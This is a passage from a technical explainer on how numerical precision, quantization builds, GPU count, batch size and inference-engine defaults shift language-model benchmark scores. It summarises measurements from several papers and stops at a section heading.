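# Comparing model evaluations run at different numerical precisions and on different hardware

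## Number formats, hardware and software behind a score

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights. To evaluate one, software loads the weights, feeds in test questions, and collects and scores the model's answers. Published results usually list the model and the test, but the score may also change when someone compresses the weights, swaps the graphics processors (GPUs), changes the software or sends the questions to a company that hosts the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five models on six pieces of software while keeping the weights, hardware and requested settings fixed. The gap between the best and worst score ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 16 percentage points. The *run configuration* is everything besides the test items that can affect a score: the weights file, its numerical precision, the hardware,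 the inference engine (the software that loads the weights and generates text, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp), the settings and the host.

Consider a model with 30 billion weights. An evaluator runs it in bf16, a 16-bit number format, on several data-centre GPUs and publishes the score. A second evaluator wants to check that score but owns a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so she downloads a 4-bit copy and repeats the test on that. The memory arithmetic explains her choice:

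- at 16 bits per weight, 30 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 60 GB
- at 4.5 bits per weight, 30 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 17 GB

Real files are close to this estimate. LM Studio's *qwen3-30b-a3b-2507*, the download page for a model of this size, lists a minimum of 17 GB of system memory. ByteShape's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507-GGUF* includes a smaller copy at 2.69 bits per weight, which takes 10.3 GB; the same calculation predicts 10.1 GB. The 16-bit original is too large for the consumer card but does not necessarily need several GPUs. Pape and colleagues ran a 30-billion-weight model in 16 bits on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model that somebody evaluated, often made by a third party with a single command.

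Here the bf16 score is the *headline result*, the score an evaluator presents as the main finding for a model on a test. If a report gives the 4-bit rerun alongside the headline result, the rerun is a *supplementary run*, an additional run under a different configuration.

### Bits for range, bits for precision

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU arithmetic, gives the form as

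x = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × mantissa

where the bias is a constant of the format. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can get, and the mantissa bits determine how many digits it keeps. Integer formats have no exponent. They offer a row of evenly spaced whole numbers, and a separate scale has to stretch that row over the values in question.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap to the next number above 1 |
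|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| INT8 | 256 whole numbers | 127 × scale | the scale, everywhere |
| 4-bit integer | 16 whole numbers | 7 × scale | the scale, everywhere |

FP16 and bf16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. bf16 has the full range of FP32 but three fewer bits of precision than FP16. Both are much less precise than FP32. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) stored the number 1.00012 in all three formats. FP32 kept it to about seven decimal places, while both 16-bit formats rounded it to exactly 1.

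"16-bit" is an incomplete description of a run because it can mean either FP16 or bf16. Pape and colleagues loaded every model in FP16 because some engines do not support FP32, while many other evaluators use bf16. A bf16 weight converts to FP16 without loss unless it is very large or very close to zero, so the conversion changes few weights, but the calculations that follow still round at different places in the two formats.

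FP8 has two encodings, E4M3 and E5M2. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it processes a prompt) and E5M2 for the gradients computed in training. FP8 evaluations will therefore mostly use E4M3.

### Rounding to a shared grid

*Quantization* means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits than the original. At 4 bits only sixteen values are available, and one set of sixteen would serve a whole model badly. Quantizers instead cut the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, writes the rule as

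q = clip(round(w ÷ s) + z), then ŵ = s × (q − z)

Here w is the original weight, s is the block's scale, z is an offset that shifts the grid, and ŵ is the weight the engine then uses. "Clip" limits q to the available whole numbers. In Q4_0, an older 4-bit type in llama.cpp, a block holds 32 weights, z is zero, and q runs from −8 to 7.

In a block with a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.034 is stored as the integer 3 and decoded as 0.03. If the block also contained a weight of 0.7, the scale would have to rise to about 0.1, and 0.034 would be decoded as zero. An outlier therefore reduces the precision of the other weights in its block, and smaller blocks limit how many weights it affects. By Kurt's standard approximation, the variance of the rounding error is the square of the grid step divided by twelve, so each additional bit cuts it to about a quarter.

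The first reason a "4-bit" file averages more than 4 bits per weight is that it also stores the scales. *A Hardware-Aware, Per-Layer Methodology for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the average as b + s/g, where b is the number of bits per weight, s is now the number of bits per scale, and g is the number of weights that share a scale. Q4_0 stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, so it averages 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits. Kaya's 4-bit builds average 4.50 bits with groups of 64 and 5.00 with groups of 32, which fits a 16-bit scale plus a 16-bit offset for each group.

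Builds also mix precisions. Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp type, keeps some blocks of the network at 6 bits, as *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) points out. Published figures for its average bits per weight differ. Kurt's text gives about 4.5, whereas the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool gives 4.89 for Llama-3.1-8B. Kurt's own file sizes support the higher figure, since his Q4_K_M file is 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit one, which works out at 4.89 bits. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, 4.5 is the figure for Q4_K, the block type from which the mixture starts. At the higher figure, the 30-billion-weight model takes up a little over 18 GB instead of 17 GB, and still fits on the 24 GB card.

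Leaving whole layers unquantized raises the average number of bits per weight further. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) describes a 12-billion-weight model that keeps its input and output layers in bf16 and stores the rest at 4.25 bits per weight. Those two layers take 2.10 GB and the rest takes 5.56 GB, so the complete model averages about 5.3 bits per weight.

The rule above leaves open how to choose the scales, and whether to adjust the weights before or during rounding. The common methods differ mainly in this:

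- Round-to-nearest applies the rule to each weight and does nothing more.
- GPTQ works through a layer in order and, after each rounding, adjusts the weights still to come so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.
- AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest activations, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.
- NF4 swaps the even spacing for sixteen levels that follow a bell curve, which places more of them near zero, where most weights lie.
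- GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, and its type codes combine a bit width, a family and a mixture: Q4_K_M is 4-bit, from the "K" family with its 256-weight super-blocks, in the medium mixture.

None of these names identifies the resulting weights. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ files have the same storage format and bits per weight as his round-to-nearest files, but the methods produce different weights. Even files with the full code Q4_K_M can differ. llama.cpp's documentation strongly recommends using an importance matrix, a file of statistics from sample text that guides the rounding, but *Integer-Exact Microscaling* made its Q4_K_M files without one. llama.cpp also lets users override the type of any single layer or requantize an already quantized file, though its documentation warns that requantizing can severely reduce quality. The useful unit for comparison is therefore the *build*, meaning one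 particular file of a model's weights, made by a named method at a named precision.

### Weights, activations and the attention cache

*Llamas on the Web* (2026) describes all of llama.cpp's quantization formats as weight-only. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, the file stores 4-bit integers, and the engine converts them back to ordinary numbers when it computes with them. Other builds quantize activations too. For example, the kernels (GPU routines) in *Integer-Exact Microscaling* compute with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. A common shorthand gives both widths, so the "w4a16" in the name of Red Hat AI's *Qwen3 30B A3B quantized.w4a16* means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

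A model file's format does not fully determine the arithmetic used to run the model. Kurt notes that some llama.cpp kernels briefly round activations to 8 bits inside a single operation, even though the file quantizes only the weights.

Engines also keep an attention cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) so that the engine doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The cache grows with the length of the text, and an operator short of memory can quantize it through an engine setting that the weights file does not record. Kurt cites work on reasoning models whose conclusions can depend on whether an experimenter quantizes the weights, the activations or the cache. An evaluator who describes a run only as "4-bit" leaves the precision of two of these unstated.

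### From prompt to score

A test question first passes through a chat template, which wraps it in the markers used in the model's training. A template can also contain other text, such as the date, which Kaya had to pin in Llama's template to keep his runs comparable. Any worked examples before the question can be formatted as one block of text or as turns of a conversation. Red Hat AI's published commands use conversation turns for some test suites but not for others. The engine may then add to the prompt, as Ollama did when it put an extra start-of-text token before prompts that Pape and colleagues had already formatted.

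Next the engine turns the text into tokens and runs them through the weights. It chooses the number format for the calculation, the kernels, and whether to reuse earlier work on prompts with the same beginning. Red Hat AI's commands leave some of this to the software. They specify vLLM as the engine and set the maximum context length (8,192 tokens for one suite and 16,384 for another), but they set both the number format and the batch size (the number of prompts the engine handles at once) to "auto". The same command could therefore run with a different batch size on a different machine.

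The GPUs do the arithmetic, and the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size all affect how they split up long sums. Yuan and colleagues varied all three, using two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, which gave twelve configurations for each model and test.

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. Under *greedy decoding*, the sampler always takes the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, and the result depends on the temperature and the random seed. Repetition penalties change the probabilities before the sampler picks, and Ollama applies one by default. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single different choice can change the rest of the reply.

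A scorer then grades the reply, either by extracting a final answer or by using a second model to judge it. The scorer's reliability can depend on earlier settings. Kaya capped replies at 128 tokens, and his judge model disagreed with human labels on 27.9% of the replies cut off by the cap, compared with 12.9% of those that ended on their own.

In the 30-billion-weight case, the two configurations might look like this:

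| Part of the configuration | Headline run | 4-bit rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | original bf16 release | Q4_K_M build from a third party |
| Activations and cache | bf16 | 16-bit, with some 8-bit steps |
| Hardware | four data-centre GPUs | one 24 GB consumer card |
| Engine | vLLM | llama.cpp |
| Batch size | 32 | 1 |
| Sampler | greedy, 2,048-token cap | greedy, 2,048-token cap |
| Host | evaluator's own machines | evaluator's own machine |

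A *provenance record* is a written account of a run's configuration, date and operator, kept with its score. Without one for each run, a reader comparing the two scores would probably attribute the whole difference to "4-bit", although five rows of the table have changed. If a *provider* (a company that hosts a model and sells access to it) had done the rerun, the evaluator might be unable to fill in most of the right-hand column.

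### Changed weights and changed arithmetic

The differences in that table have two causes. One is quantization, which changes the weights. Kaya treats a quantized build as the original weights plus a fixed error, W′ = W + E. Every machine that loads the file gets the same E, so rerunning the build cannot average the error away. To check that his software added no differences of its own, Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the same bf16 weights for each of two models, and every reply matched token for token.

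Changing the GPU, the number of GPUs or the batch size does not change the weights W, only the order of the arithmetic. With limited precision, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Yuan and colleagues found that this kind of variation nearly disappears when the calculation runs in FP32. Running a quantized model in FP32 does not restore the precision its weights lost in quantization.

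A new engine can involve both causes, as well as mistakes in the prompt, so the second evaluator cannot tell from a single rerun which of them moved her score. An intermediate run can show which it was. Kaya made a bf16 version for llama.cpp and compared his Q4_K_M builds with that, rather than with bf16 results from other software. The second evaluator cannot do the same because 60 GB of weights will not fit on her card. Someone with the larger machine would have to run her 4-bit build there, or run the 16-bit model in her engine.

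## Experiments that change the GPU, the number of GPUs or the batch size

The same weights file, run in the same engine with greedy decoding, can give different answers on different machines, even though nothing in the run is random. The answers differ because computers round sums. The effect on a score ranges from nothing to several percentage points, depending largely on how many questions the test has and how long the replies are.

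### From a rounded sum to a different answer

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the effect of the order of addition with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, which the computer rounds after each addition. Neighbouring bf16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding less than half of that (about 0.0039) to 1 has no effect.

- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, and 0.0043 + 1.0 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
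- Large number early: 0.0016 + 1.0 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0, and 1.0 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds down to 1.0 again.

FP32 gives the same total in both orders here, but with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the two FP32 totals differ in their last binary digits.

Nearly every number a language model computes is a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms. GPUs split the terms into groups, add up each group and then add the group totals together. The grouping depends on the run configuration.

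Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, explain how the number of GPUs can change the grouping of sums under tensor parallelism, the default way to spread a model over the GPUs in one machine. In some layers, each GPU computes complete outputs, so the number of GPUs makes no difference. In others, each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their partial totals together. Two GPUs would add eight terms as (a+b+c+d) + (e+f+g+h), while four would add them as (a+b) + (c+d) + (e+f) + (g+h). Pipeline parallelism, which puts whole layers on different GPUs, does not change this grouping.

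Batch size changes how a single GPU groups the additions in a sum. A large batch gives every core complete sums to compute, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum across several cores. The kernel may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which has its own internal order of addition.

The type of GPU matters because the manufacturer's software uses different kernels on each generation of chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that different cards of the same model produce bit-identical results. A provenance record therefore needs the GPU's exact model but not its serial number.

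These differences are tiny and have a visible effect only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of bf16 runs from Yuan and colleagues, the leading candidates were "know" and "have". Their probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91% in the first run and 46.64% and 46.65% in the second, so greedy decoding chose "know" in the first and "have" in the second. The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 in the raw scores behind the probabilities. Adjacent bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single score that rounded the other way could account for the tie.

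From that token on, the two runs continue different texts. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, to write 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman, and repeated the request 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The complete replies included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

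### Batch size or thread timing

Many people attribute such results to timing. GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, and if the GPU adds their results in that order, the total is unpredictable too. Yuan and colleagues say that thread scheduling sets the order of the sum. Horace He, lead author of the September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post, quotes their description and argues that it misses the main cause.

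As his first piece of evidence, he multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results that were identical to the last bit. Timing affects a total only when cores add to it as they finish, an operation called an atomic add, and he says that generating text with a language model normally involves none. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, also states that the kernels used to generate text do not use atomic adds. Zhang and colleagues still list thread scheduling as a cause of differing results in kernels that split a sum between cores. He answers that most software libraries now combine the partial sums in a fixed order.

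On this account, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same replies. A customer of a hosted model cannot control that set, because the server batches their requests with other customers' requests. The batch size changes with demand, which changes the order of addition and makes the answers appear random to the customer. He notes that servers built on CPUs or on TPUs (Google's AI chips) would have the same problem. When he switched to kernels whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

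I find little reason to doubt this for hosted models, but it has a more encouraging implication for evaluators who run their own machines.

Sending the same prompts, in the same batches, to the same hardware should produce the same replies, and Kaya's token-for-token match on 100 regenerated replies is consistent with that. The dispute over timing does not affect the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who changed the batch size and the number of GPUs on purpose.

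*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* found that adding prompts to a batch generally, but not always, changed the outputs for a given prompt. During prompt processing, the differences shrank as the text grew longer and vanished above 4,000 tokens. During generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 occasionally gave identical results.

### Twelve configurations of the same model

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives the most detailed measurements of the effect on scores. It tested four models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and could use up to 32,768 tokens per reply. The other two were limited to 2,048. The tests were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and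 hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

The twelve configurations combined two or four GPUs, of type L40S or A100, with a batch size of 8, 16 or 32. Each configuration ran in bf16, FP16 and FP32, always with vLLM and greedy decoding. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points, in the order bf16 / FP16 / FP32.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
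|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench easy | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
| LiveCodeBench medium | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
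| LiveCodeBench hard | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

FP32 removes more than half of the variation in every case except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the medium programming problems, where the variation falls only from 0.70 to 0.44. FP16 reduces it considerably for the two ordinary models, but for the reasoning models FP16 is sometimes no better than bf16.

The replies changed far more than the scores did. On MATH500 in bf16, 99.6% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's replies differed somewhere among the twelve configurations, with the differences starting at about the 65th token on average. In FP32, only 5.8% differed, and the differences started much later. The bf16 accuracy varied by only about one point, since different replies can reach the same answer.

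Reply length also varied widely. For the same model on AIME'24, the standard deviation of a question's reply length averaged 9,190 tokens in bf16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the bf16 figure was 211 tokens. In research that aims to shorten a model's reasoning, the effect of a hardware change could therefore be mistaken for a success or failure of the method.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, but saw no clear pattern in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's standard deviation on AIME'24 was 13.47 points with four L40S cards and 3.33 with two, but each figure rests on three runs. They prefer a more sensitive measure, the variation in the top token's probability before the replies diverge. This variation was slightly smaller with larger batches and slightly larger on A100s than on L40S cards. It was generally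 larger with four GPUs than with two on the L40S, but not on the A100. All of these effects were small compared with the effect of choosing bf16 or FP16.

### How far the nine-point figure generalises

Later papers tend to repeat the 9.15-point figure, usually as "up to 9%" variation. It is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst runs can be wider. On the six A100 configurations alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 36.7% and 53.3% on AIME'24.

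That gap is five questions. AIME'24 has only 30, so each is worth 3.3 points. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every change of configuration redrew the outcome of every question, with a 45% chance of success each time. The standard deviation would be

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 30) ≈ 9.1 points

so the published figure is about as large as independent changes on a test this short could be expected to produce. The same calculation for 500 questions and a success rate of 87%, roughly this model's score on MATH500, gives 1.5 points, and the measured value was 1.04. Outside AIME'24, none of the bf16 figures in the table exceeds 2.31 points.

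Yuan and colleagues suggest that the variation grows with problem difficulty, but their standard deviations don't show this clearly. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation was 1.67 points on the easy programming problems, 2.28 on the medium and 1.19 on the hard. However, the model solved only about 6% of the hard problems, so 1.19 points is a large fraction of its score on them.

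For the 30-billion-weight model from the previous section, a rough planning figure would be a standard deviation of one point per run on a 500-question test. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, even without quantization. The second evaluator could therefore see her 4-bit score fall by two points even if the 4-bit weights had no effect. The one-point figure comes from models a quarter of the size, so it is only a starting point.

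Evidence on larger models is thin. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs and found more than four points of variation on AIME'24, which is little more than one question. Their other tests, on models of up to 32 billion weights, checked only whether outputs matched. Thinking Machines Lab counted how many different texts a 235-billion-weight model produced from one prompt, but did not score them. Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, may be more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small numerical change can make the router pick entirely different ones.

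Scores on tests with short answers seem to vary less when the hardware changes. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. When the GPU changed, its accuracy on three large question-answering sets varied with a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, compared with 2.16 on HumanEval, a much smaller programming test. Changing the precision barely affected the question-answering scores either, but individual answers still changed. On one science question, the 8-bit run chose D and the two 16-bit runs chose C. The correct answer was A, so all three runs got the same score on that question.

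### When activations have only 8 bits

All of these experiments used unquantized weights, except for the 8-bit runs of LLaDA. Some quantization methods make a model much more sensitive to its batch. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared two methods in Hugging Face's Transformers library. LLM.int8() rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, except for unusually large activations, which it handles in 16 bits. NF4 stores the weights in 4 bits and leaves the activations in 16.

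They gave six models, all below 2 billion weights, 500 questions from HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct and a hallucinated answer. They then regrouped the same questions into different batches:

| Format | Answers that changed when the batches changed | Answers that changed when padding was added |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | at most 0.6% | at most 0.4% |
| LLM.int8() | 0.8–6.4% | 2.2–5.6% |
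| NF4 | at most 0.4% | at most 0.2% |

Abbas and colleagues tested the effect of padding, the filler tokens that bring prompts to equal length, on three of the models. Repeating a run with the same batches and padding changed no answers, so LLM.int8() is deterministic. But regrouping the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as switching from FP16 to 8 bits did, and in two models it changed more answers than the switch.

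LLM.int8() keeps large activations in 16 bits and uses the whole batch to decide which ones, so this step was a possible cause of the batch dependence. Abbas and colleagues switched this step off, and the dependence remained in five of the six models. (The sixth degraded so badly without this step that its result is uninformative.) When they kept practically all activations in 16 bits, the dependence disappeared. Rounding activations to 8 bits is therefore enough to cause it. For example, if the 8-bit grid has a step of 0.1, activations of 0.3499 and 0.3501 are rounded to 0.3 and 0.4, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes 0.1.

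Safety labels also changed. The team gave SmolLM2-1.7B the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, first in the original order and then shuffled. In FP16, 92% of the replies were identical in both orders and one refusal label changed. In 8 bits, only 4% were identical and 35 labels changed, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. Those changes largely cancelled out, so 8-bit quantization raised the refusal rate by a similar amount in both orders, 9.2 percentage points in the original and 10.0 in the shuffled. For Gemma-3-1B, 50 labels changed in 8 bits and 7 in FP16.

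Abbas and colleagues recommend running every precision at batch size one, or at least with the same batches and padding, and reporting how many 8-bit answers change when the batches change. Their results cover only small models and one 8-bit method. It is an open question whether other formats with 8-bit activations behave the same way, but nothing obvious in the mechanism would prevent it.

### Remedies and their costs

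The simplest remedy is to calculate in FP32, but according to Yuan and colleagues this doubles both memory use and running time compared with bf16. A 30-billion-weight model would need 120 GB for its weights alone. Yuan and colleagues also propose LayerCast, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the weights in bf16 and converting them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.33% on AIME'24 on all six A100 configurations, and fewer than 3.4% of its replies on MATH500 diverged.

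FP32 makes disagreements rare but doesn't rule them out. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that A100, L40S and H100 cards still compute slightly different scores in FP32, and that the chosen tokens agree only because the differences are usually too small to change which token scores highest. The paper provides kernels that make the results of a model's linear layers, which do most of the multiplication, bit-identical on all three cards.

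Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition instead of the precision. For matrix multiplication, they use one kernel setup for every batch size, which reduces speed by about 20%. Attention is harder because long texts force the kernel to split the sum. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250, and into a different number of pieces at another batch size. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Generating 1,000 short replies with an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds in the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

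SGLang now has a deterministic mode of this kind. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput drop of up to 52% for Llama-3 models on H100s. *LLM-42* argues that fixing one order for all batch sizes is stricter than necessary. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), its alternative generates text with ordinary fast kernels, checks the tokens afterwards and rolls back when a check fails. The overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need determinism, so the method suits a provider with mixed traffic better than an evaluator, who would want determinism for every question.

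Batch-invariant kernels do not help when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues instead add the terms in a fixed tree, for instance ((a+b)+(c+d)) + ((e+f)+(g+h)), which stays the same whether one GPU holds all eight terms or eight GPUs hold one each. This method and batch-invariant kernels together give bit-identical results in vLLM across different numbers of GPUs.

The other approach is to average over the variation. Yuan and colleagues sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7 on the six A100 configurations and compared the mean scores. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in bf16, the standard deviation between configurations was 5.44 points with a single greedy run, 1.72 with the mean of 16 sampled runs and 0.37 with the mean of 64. On MATH500, averaging four sampled runs gave a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.6 points for all four models. The drawback is the number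 of replies needed, since 64 runs of AIME'24 require 1,920.

With enough samples, precision matters less. At 64 runs the FP32 figure for the same model was 0.74, higher than bf16's 0.37, probably because of the randomness of sampling rather than a fault in FP32. Averaging also guards against relying on one reply per question, as a greedy score does even when another machine can reproduce it exactly. The FP32 greedy score of 43.33% was perfectly repeatable, but the sampled mean was about 54%. The two decoding methods need not give the same score.

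Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators with enough compute sample repeatedly and report the mean accuracy, average reply length and error bars. For evaluators with only enough compute for one greedy run, they recommend FP32. Repeated sampling requires no control over kernels or precision, so evaluators can also use it on a model that runs on a provider's servers.

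## Experiments that change the inference software

Changing the inference engine can change a score much more than changing the GPU, because the engine handles the prompt and picks each token as well as doing the arithmetic. Pape and colleagues compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with their reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. Transformers generated only about 12 tokens per second with Qwen3 30B, compared with 137 for SGLang, so evaluators of larger models have good reason to use a faster engine.

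### Six implementations on one GPU

The five models had between 4 and 30 billion weights, and two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B, were reasoning models. All five were tested on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems).

Pape and colleagues ran everything on a single H100 with FP16 weights, greedy decoding and one prompt at a time, so that the engine would be the only difference. They applied each model's chat template themselves so that the engines would receive the same text, and they repeated every configuration with twelve random seeds.

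The table shows eight of the twenty combinations of model and test. Scores are percentages, and the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores across the six implementations.

| Model | Test | Transformers | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 78.47 | 61.87 (Ollama) | 78.47 (Transformers) | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 84.23 | 74.30 (Ollama) | 84.53 (LMDeploy) | 10.2 |
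| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GPQA | 33.33 | 27.27 (Ollama) | 35.86 (LMDeploy) | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | LiveCodeBench | 61.71 | 56.00 (Ollama) | 61.71 (Transformers) | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | GPQA | 45.45 | 40.15 (vLLM) | 45.45 (Transformers, Ollama) | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | GPQA | 35.86 | 34.81 (vLLM) | 38.89 (llama.cpp) | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 90.83 | 90.45 (three engines) | 90.83 (Transformers) | 0.4 |
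| Qwen3 30B | GSM8K | 91.74 | 91.72 (vLLM) | 91.81 (Ollama) | 0.1 |

The "up to 16.6 percentage points" in the abstract is the largest of the twenty spreads. The median is about 3.3 points, and seven are one point or less. Each spread covers six implementations, so two picked at random will usually differ by less.

More answers changed than the drop in score would suggest. When DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B ran in Ollama on GSM8K, its final answer differed from the reference on 27.37% of the questions, or about 361, while its score fell by the equivalent of 219 questions.

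The twelve seeds add less information than their number suggests because greedy decoding does not use the seed. Most engines produced exactly the same GPQA and GSM8K scores every time, but vLLM's GPQA score for Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.56 points, even with one prompt at a time. The cause is unclear, but the result shows that controlling the machine and the batches does not guarantee repeatable scores.

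### Defaults that change the prompt or the sampler

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature at a time, using Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 4B. The table gives the range of each change's effects on accuracy, in percentage points, across the models and engines it applied to.

| Change | Engines | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra start-of-text token | Ollama, LMDeploy | +4.70 to +8.34 | 0 to +4.55 |
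| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | 0 to +11.67 | 0 to +2.02 |
| Turn off prefix caching | llama.cpp, Ollama, SGLang, vLLM | −1.06 to +0.46 | −1.01 to +3.54 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | SGLang, vLLM | 0 to +0.15 | −1.52 to +1.52 |
| Change how ties are broken | LMDeploy | −0.45 to +0.06 | −3.54 to 0 |

The first two rows concern defaults that a user can correct. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token even with its "raw" option switched on, and LMDeploy added one for the DeepSeek model. In Ollama, removing the token raised the GSM8K score by 8.34 points for Llama and 7.35 points for DeepSeek. In LMDeploy, removing it raised DeepSeek's score by 4.70 points. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no such token.

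Ollama's default repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the usual form of the rule, the engine divides a positive raw score by the penalty. A repeated token with a score of 22 would drop to 20 and rank below a new token with a score of 21. This is a poor default for mathematics, where a solution has to reuse the same numbers from line to line. Setting the penalty to 1.0, which disables it, raised DeepSeek's GSM8K score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67. Qwen3 4B's score did not change.

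For DeepSeek, the separate gains from the two corrections add up to 19.02 points, more than the 16.60-point gap they are supposed to explain. The effects must therefore overlap, so neither correction has a fixed share of the gap. Together they could plausibly account for the whole gap.

### Numerical drift

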